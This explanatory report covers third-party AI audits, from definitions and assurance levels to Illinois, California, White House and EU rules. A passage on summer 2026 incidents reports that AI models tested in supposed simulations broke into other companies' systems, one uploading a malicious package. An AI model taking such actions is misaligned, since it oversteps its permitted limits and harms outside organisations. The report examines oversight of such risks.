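# Third-Party AI Audits: Who Wants Them, What Auditors Do and How the Work Is Growing

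## What is an AI audit, and how does it differ from an evaluation or a certificate?

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against written requirements. An auditor collects evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports a conclusion. An audit may cover a program that ranks job applicants, the way a bank manages all its AI tools, or the safety measures around the most capable general models. Customers, regulators, insurers and the public depend on such systems but can seldom inspect them, because companies keep many technical details confidential and understanding those details takes expertise. An outside auditor who sees the confidential material can tell them whether the evidence supports the company's claims.

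People use the word "audit" loosely, along with several related terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American bills and industry plans, uses "third-party assessment" for practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI. British officials prefer "assurance", which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance is the broadest of these terms and includes audits, tests and certificates.

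### Where the practice comes from

The vocabulary of AI auditing is mixed because the practice grew out of several older ones. Accountants have long checked companies' financial statements for investors and lenders. Laboratories test products for safety, and the international terms for that work grew out of a short list that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) traces to the certification of manufactured goods. When companies began to give their data to cloud and payroll providers, accountants started to report on those providers' security as well. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, argued that AI auditors had much to learn from financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, took financial auditing as their model and called for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors.

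Researchers and journalists started a separate tradition of auditing in the 2010s. In *Gender Shades* (2018), researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested commercial programs that classify faces by sex and found far more errors on darker-skinned women. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, cited the project as an example of an audit by people who had no contract with the company they examined. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), individuals and organisations were by then auditing products from hiring tools to facial recognition. Yet the same paper opens with a remark by Meredith Whittaker, then of AI Now, that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". Usage was still loose two years later, when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) applied the word "audit" to structured evaluations and described the norms for such work as unsettled.

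### Three roles and four parts

The accountants' rules are the clearest guide to how an audit is structured. XRB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014) is New Zealand's text of ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial figures. It sets out three main roles: the responsible party (the audited company), which answers for the thing being examined; the practitioner (the auditor), who examines it; and the intended users (the readers), who will rely on the report.

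BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a guide from a firm that sells AI audits, adds two further roles. A measurer applies the criteria to the system, and an engaging party commissions the work. The engaging party may be a regulator or the audited company itself, which then hires its own examiner. Even then, the company and the auditor have separate jobs. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a rulebook from the US overseer of company auditors, an auditor may help a client gather information, but the client must answer for its own statement and cannot base it solely on the auditor's tests.

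Every audit also has a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The subject can be almost anything that has to meet a requirement, and ISO gives products, processes, data, claims and whole organisations as examples. The criteria are the written requirements, which must be set in advance so that the auditor knows what to look for. The evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, and the auditor has to judge its quantity and quality. The conclusion goes into a written report. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to refuse a job if the client restricts the work so tightly that no conclusion would be possible, unless the law requires the auditor to accept it.

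The criteria deserve the closest reading. Under ISAE 3000, they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers of the report. A promise that a system is "safe and trustworthy" is too vague without further definition, because two competent auditors could study the same system and disagree. Under PCAOB rules, auditors must turn down work when the criteria are that vague, but the client may write the criteria if the auditor checks them for bias and gaps. A company can therefore pass an audit against fairly undemanding rules it wrote itself, and the report will still be accurate.

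### One chatbot, six kinds of check

Suppose a software company called Tern sells shops a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. Tern built the chatbot on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer.

An evaluation measures what the chatbot does. Testers send it 1,000 questions about refunds and find that 940 answers match the shop's policy. This result is not a pass or a fail, because nobody has stated how many correct answers are enough. Its value also depends on the quality of the questions, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluations which reliably measure what their makers intend are notoriously hard to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation behind it. It pairs evaluation with verification,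 which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model.

In red-teaming, the testers act as attackers and try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's address or grant a refund that the policy forbids. They then give Tern a list of the attacks that worked. A short list may mean that the chatbot resists attacks well or that the testers ran out of time.

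An audit starts from requirements. Suppose Tern's contracts promise at least 980 correct answers in every 1,000, a human on request, and the deletion of all transcripts after 30 days. The score of 940 now counts as a failure. The auditor asks how the testers chose their questions, repeats some of the tests, reads the logs and interviews the staff who handle complaints. The auditor may discover that Tern keeps transcripts for a year, which nobody could have learned by questioning the chatbot.

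For an attestation, Tern's managers first state, for instance, that from January to June their controls kept outsiders from reading customers' chats. A licensed accountant then examines the evidence and signs a conclusion on that statement. SOC 2 reports, which cover service companies' controls over their clients' data, are attestations. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the American accountants' body AICPA stresses that they are not certificates. In the ISO vocabulary used in product testing, however, an attestation is any statement that something meets its requirements, so a certificate and a company's own "declaration" are both attestations.

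A certificate contains less information than a full report. A certification body audits Tern's management of its AI against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, and issues a certificate for a set period if Tern passes. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if Tern later falls short. A shop that sees the certificate knows that Tern has passed and what the certificate covers, but not how many of Tern's refund answers are right, because the audit was not designed to measure that.

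Conformity assessment, in its legal sense, is the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets the law before selling it. Tern's refund chatbot would not ordinarily need one under the European Union's AI Act, but a version that decided who qualifies for social benefits would, because the Act treats that use as high-risk. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes this assessment as external, but the Act lets some makers carry it out themselves, so the term alone doesn't show that an outsider has examined the system. ISO uses the term more broadly, for any demonstration that something meets the requirements set for it, including testing and certification.

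### First, second and third parties

Tern's own testers are a first party. A shop that tries the chatbot before buying it is a second party, because it has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of Tern and has no such interest. Under ISO's definitions, a consultant who audits Tern on its behalf and under its control still does first-party work, even if Tern doesn't employ them. ISO also counts regulators that enforce consumer protection law as second parties, because they represent users.

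An auditor can take Tern's money and still be a third party under ISO's definitions, as long as Tern does not control it, because ISO keeps the three labels separate from the legal parties to a contract. The AI Now Institute used "third-party" more narrowly, only for journalists, researchers and others who had no contract with their target. ISO also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (freedom from bias or conflicts of interest). An auditor who hopes for Tern's business next year may be independent but not impartial.

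### Levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how thorough they are. Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, explains how the wording of the conclusion shows which level applies. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion directly, for example that Tern's account of its chatbot is fair. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that nothing came up to suggest that the account is materially wrong. Limited assurance involves fewer tests or smaller samples, so the auditor is more likely to have missed something. Even reasonable assurance always leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion.

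Limited assurance can provide quite different levels of confidence. An accountant who reviews a company's half-year accounts can rely on last year's full audit and a double-entry bookkeeping system. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet, where comparisons with earlier trends may provide little evidence. Many AI systems are probably closer to the carbon footprint example, with short track records and measures that their makers devised recently. Buyers of such systems should read what the auditor did rather than rely on the label.

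Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for developers of the most capable models, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Fortune compares AAL-1 to the limited-access outside testing that AI labs already arrange. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information and considers risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they judged that nobody had the technical and organisational means to achieve AAL-3 or AAL-4.

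### Who checks the checker?

None of this helps if the auditor is incompetent, so certifiers are checked too. A certification body checks Tern, and an accreditation body checks the certification body's competence and impartiality. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, describes the job in *Accreditation vs Certification* as to "check the checkers". Tern therefore holds a certificate and its certifier holds an accreditation, so a software company that calls itself "accredited" after passing an audit is using the wrong term. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026 they have done so within Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older international networks, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced.

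Each accreditation covers only particular work. In UKAS's example, a laboratory accredited to test saliva for Covid-19 antigens may not be accredited to test other samples or for other antigens. Similarly, a long record of certifying factory quality does not qualify a certifier to judge AI. ISO (2025) partly addressed this with ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on what certifiers of AI management systems must be able to do. Accreditation bodies also use it to assess those certifiers. Accountants who sign attestations are regulated under a different system. In the United States, they need a state licence and their work goes through peer review, as Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy. Auditors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, had no accreditation programme of their own when Brundage and colleagues called for one in January 2026.

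### Company, system or model

Two AI audits may have little in common because they can examine different things. One kind examines how an organisation manages its AI. The auditor checks whether Tern has put somebody in charge of risks, assesses them before a launch, and acts on complaints. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 are based on this kind of audit. They appeal mostly to corporate customers, who have many suppliers to screen and cannot examine each product in detail.

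Other buyers want to know how a particular system in use, such as a chatbot or a hiring program, treats the people who encounter it. An employer, hospital or public agency has to answer for the results, and even a well-run supplier can sell a tool that works badly for some people. Employment and health care regulators have the same concern.

The remaining subject of an audit is a general model and the safety practices around it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They want auditors to examine how criminals could use such a model, how it might misbehave unprompted, whether thieves could steal it, and how it affects its users. They argue that testing the model alone would miss much of this, because risk also comes from the developer's hardware, decision-making and internal use of unreleased models.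 The natural readers of such an audit are governments, investors, insurers and the many businesses that build on the model.

Tern is one of those businesses. Its auditor can count wrong answers about refunds but cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model or guards it against tampering. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company like Tern is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Even a thorough audit of the model would not be enough on its own, because it would not show whether the chatbot gets a shop's refund policy right.

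## Why are governments asking for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI?

The first laws on frontier developers relied on what those companies wrote about themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect a year later. Both require the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models, but neither requires anyone outside the company to check whether its staff follow the framework. Lawmakers who call for audits mostly want to add that check.

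Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of these companies. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California followed in September with two laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. At the end of that month, six companies promised the White House they would bring in external auditors, though they face no penalty if they don't.

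### Frameworks that nobody had to check

The three state laws set the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and impose similar duties to publish frameworks, describe new models and report serious incidents, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins. California and New York also require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The firm calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer that seldom hires outsiders could presumably comply by describing that practice accurately.

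The states can penalise developers that break these laws, by up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York. But officials first have to learn of a violation, and a published framework doesn't show whether staff ran the tests it describes. Incident reports, due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, reach officials only after something has gone wrong. An employee may report a problem sooner, but regulators can't rely on that. An annual audit would produce information even in years without incidents.

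The law firm Cooley describes the Illinois law as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. Lawmakers had precedents outside frontier AI for requiring audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits, and Cooley finds a similar requirement in South Carolina's rules on the design of online services for children.

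Pritzker also said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, but that many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, with the audit as its most notable addition. Because the thresholds match, nearly every developer that falls under the California or New York law will also fall under the Illinois one if it develops, offers or runs a frontier model in Illinois. The Illinois audit requirement could therefore reach most of the American industry.

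### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Pressure for outside checks grew in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's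 *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These cases strengthened the argument for examining companies as well as models. A standard test of the finished model might not have revealed the stray internet connection, because the fault was in how the company ran its tests. An auditor who examined how the company isolates its tests would have had a reason to look for it. Nobody can know whether an audit would have prevented the break-ins. But the public learned of the four Claude cases because Anthropic disclosed them, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act had left the public dependent on companies to disclose such cases.

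The incidents can explain only part of the demand for audits, because Anthropic made the first of these disclosures on 30 July, more than three weeks after Pritzker had signed the Illinois law. Their influence is easier to see in the White House Accord of 29 September. Its signatories are to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in the Reuters report *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026). The incidents also gave critics an argument that voluntary promises were too weak. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited them when he questioned the White House's faith in self-policing. He expected the consequences of such events to grow as models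 improve.

### What Illinois will require

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. The audit requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with less revenue would have to publish a report on each new model it covers but would not need an auditor.

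The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of shoppers the wrong refund and a hiring tool that treats women unfairly are both far outside this definition.

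The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks from using models inside the company. Section 10 also covers the reports that accompany new models and the summaries of internal risks that the developer sends to the state, normally every three months.

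Illinois leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. Suppose the company that supplies the model behind Tern's refund chatbot promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60 out of 100. The auditor can find out whether staff ran the test before release, what the score was and whether the company added the safeguards. The company can pass even if 60 is far too lenient, because it chose the number and the Act does not require the auditor to judge that choice. The recommendations in the auditor's report must also concern compliance.

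Section 10 does give the auditor one way to examine whether a developer's claims about risk are true. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If the company said its model posed little danger despite contrary results from its own tests, an auditor would have grounds to report a deviation.

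The statute limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", although both Cooley and Latham & Watkins describe it as a check of compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the main protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20. An auditor would still look at how the developer's framework deals with incidents, since that is one of the framework's ten subjects, but would not have to verify that the developer had reported each incident to the state on time.

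**Who may do the work.** The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but cannot make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. No state body approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies. It is unclear whether such rules can keep an auditor independent, and Latham & Watkins expect them to leave few qualified candidates at first.

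The developer must supply all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. It may also impose security rules, such as restricting note-taking, forbidding the auditor to copy or remove documents, and requiring the auditor to read them on its premises. These precautions make sense because thieves and rivals would value some of the material, but they also make it harder for an auditor to keep the evidence behind a conclusion. The Act does not mention access to the models themselves, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests, rather than only read the results of old ones, would have to argue that the audit required that access.

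Besides the verdict, the report must explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Readers need these details because "substantially complied" is a loose standard. A verdict based on interviews and policy documents deserves less confidence than one based on test records, and the report should show which evidence the auditor relied on.

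After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a short overview of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. If the two state offices request the report, they also receive it with redactions. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The Act gives officials no routine way to obtain an unredacted report, but it exempts any in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

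**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue. A court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the requirement covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the leading developers. An unfavourable audit report is not itself a violation, but it may contain evidence that the developer failed to follow its framework. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. Companies that take this advice may be guarded with their auditors. Section 25, which sets these penalties, includes none for careless auditors.

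The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start to file basic information about themselves with the state. The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. A company that later passes the revenue threshold has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30-day publication period starts only when the developer receives the report. The first public report may therefore appear well after January 2028.

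Developers may be able to satisfy Illinois by following federal rules instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment, which is more than Section 10 requires. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers watch for such a framework, though it describes the Trump administration as hesitant to impose prescriptive rules on AI.

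### California regulates the auditors

California has two new laws on AI audits, but it does not require companies to undergo them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day in September 2026, and CIO Dive described them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. SB 813 states that nobody has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, offering or running an AI system in the state.

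SB 813 sets up an optional mark of quality for AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors it has designated as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance after a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and on funding changes that could affect their independence.

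The law covers AI of every kind, so its effect on frontier developers will depend on whether they see a reason to use a designated auditor. Early drafts gave them a strong one. The first draft about AI let a developer use a model's certificate as a defence when sued over injury or damage. A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is better for injured people, because a certificate can't defeat their claim, but developers have less to gain from an audit.

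According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill requires the same agency to open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A frontier developer could still lawfully choose not to have its compliance with SB 53 audited, but if it did choose an audit, it would need a registered auditor from 2029.

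Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and give each client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair their judgement. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove offenders from it and refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

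Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the profession was ready for a register. Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, reported on a committee hearing about an earlier version of AB 1405. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to financial audits and said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, saying there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. She argued that a register without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust.

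The final pair of laws only partly addresses Bennett's point. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations a year before the registry deadline, which gives auditors some guidance. But those criteria apply only to auditors who want the optional designation, while the registry is for everyone who sells a covered audit. One draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission develop standards for how auditors assess AI. The enacted version has the agency consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and identify standards that others have written. The agency will have few to choose from if good standards for frontier audits do not exist by then.

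Virginia's HB 797 is more tentative still. It provides for a study and does not require audits.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what the administration calls an accord on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) described it as a regime of self-regulation.

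The accord has four layers. The first is internal controls, with which a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The areas it names include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, a team inside the company makes sure that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal and external auditors and from the teams that run the controls. Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both.

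The text did not originally include dates. Officials from the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on the White House's statement. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

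The order of these dates is awkward for an auditor. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an audit firm a month before it must have any minimum standards in place. Until those standards exist, the auditor has no settled criteria for judging the controls. Even afterwards, "operating as intended" will mean operating as the company intended, unless the signatories agree on something stricter. The accord provides for regular meetings where they are to set common standards and best practices.

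The auditor's job is also unclear. The December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which suggests continuous work on the models. The September text describes an assessment of the company's controls, which an evaluator may do instead of an auditor. A company might therefore hire an accounting firm to review its procedures or a research group to test its models. It could plausibly claim to have kept the promise either way, although the two would produce very different evidence.

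In September, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". His task force has since agreed the dates with the companies, but the accord gives it no power to enforce them, and a company that misses one faces no penalty. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board committee, with no provision for publishing them or sending them to the government.

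Reactions in September were mixed. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already did, or had committed to, some of what they promised. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

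Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies are on record supporting outside audits because they signed the accord. It calls its controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them, and allows for writing them into law over time. That will make it harder for the companies to argue later that such audits are unworkable.

### Proposals in Congress

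Congress has not required frontier developers to undergo audits, and there are several competing proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that rules written with the leading companies' help would serve those companies.

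Anthropic had also been circulating in Congress a confidential bill that Politico published on 16 October. In that version, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

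Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer switch to federal rules only if those rules are at least as demanding as the state's. But a federal law that overrode SB 315 could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place, whether or not it replaced them with an equivalent.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, but rules out interpreting this as a licensing or clearance requirement. Officials can use this access to test the models themselves, and it does not require an outside auditor.

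### External evaluators in the European code

The European Union has gone further than the United States on outside testing, though not on audits of whole companies. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet these requirements.

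Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. The code allows two exceptions. A developer can do without external evaluators if its model is similar to, or no riskier than, one already shown to be safe. It can also do so if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

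These are evaluations rather than audits. The outsiders test what a model can do, and the developer uses their findings in a report it submits to the Commission's AI Office. The outsiders do not judge whether the company has followed its own safety framework, which is the main task of the auditor in Illinois. A company that operates in both the EU and Illinois could need one set of outsiders to test its models and another to check its compliance.

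Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers either way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a large developer, the maximum EU fine is many times the maximum penalty in Illinois.

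### The rules compared

| Instrument | Covers | What gets checked | Who sees the result | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside check; developers describe their own use of third parties | The public sees the developer's framework and reports | Binding in California since January 2026 and in New York from January 2027; no audit required |
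| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | The developer sees everything; the public and the state see a summary and a redacted report | Binding; **annual audit required** from 1 January 2028; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation, for any kind of AI | The auditor's expertise, methods and independence | The state agency and the legislature receive yearly reports from designated auditors | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; designation optional; no audit required |
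| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | The auditor's registration details and conduct | The public sees the registry; the client receives the audit report | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029; no audit required |
| Virginia HB 797 | No developer or auditor | Study only | Not applicable | No audit required |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Whether internal controls operate as intended | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary; auditor to be in place by 31 December 2026; no penalty and no date for finishing |
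| Amodei's plan and Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Outside testing in Amodei's plan; work by unlicensed evaluators in the draft bill | Not settled | Proposals only |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The models, through tests by independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The Commission's AI Office | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding, with fines since August 2026 |

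## What outside checks do governments require of AI used in hiring, health care and public services?

Rules for AI in hiring, health care and public services depend on the tool's purpose, so a small company's program for ranking job applicants can face stricter rules than a much larger general model. Few of these rules require an outside auditor. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of them, lets the makers of hiring tools and benefits systems check their own products. New York City began requiring outside audits of hiring software in 2023, five years before Illinois's audits of frontier developers are due to start. But in practice employers decide whether the city's law applies to them, and few seem to have published an audit.

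### Most high-risk systems in Europe need no outside assessor

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. The second is that it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In either case, the system's maker, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an adequate level of accuracy and security. The provider must then show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

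In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider does that assessment alone. Article 43, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes, assigns these areas a procedure called internal control that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out outside assessments. The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. If Tern, the chatbot company from the first section, built a version of its chatbot that decided who qualifies for social benefits, its own staff could do all of this.

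The exception is biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. A provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor specifications exist. The standards are late, so demand for outside assessments of biometric systems could be higher at first than later.

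Some of that work will not go to private assessors. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. The Commission is also responsible for the outside assessments of systems that its AI Office supervises, mainly those developed by the same corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on.

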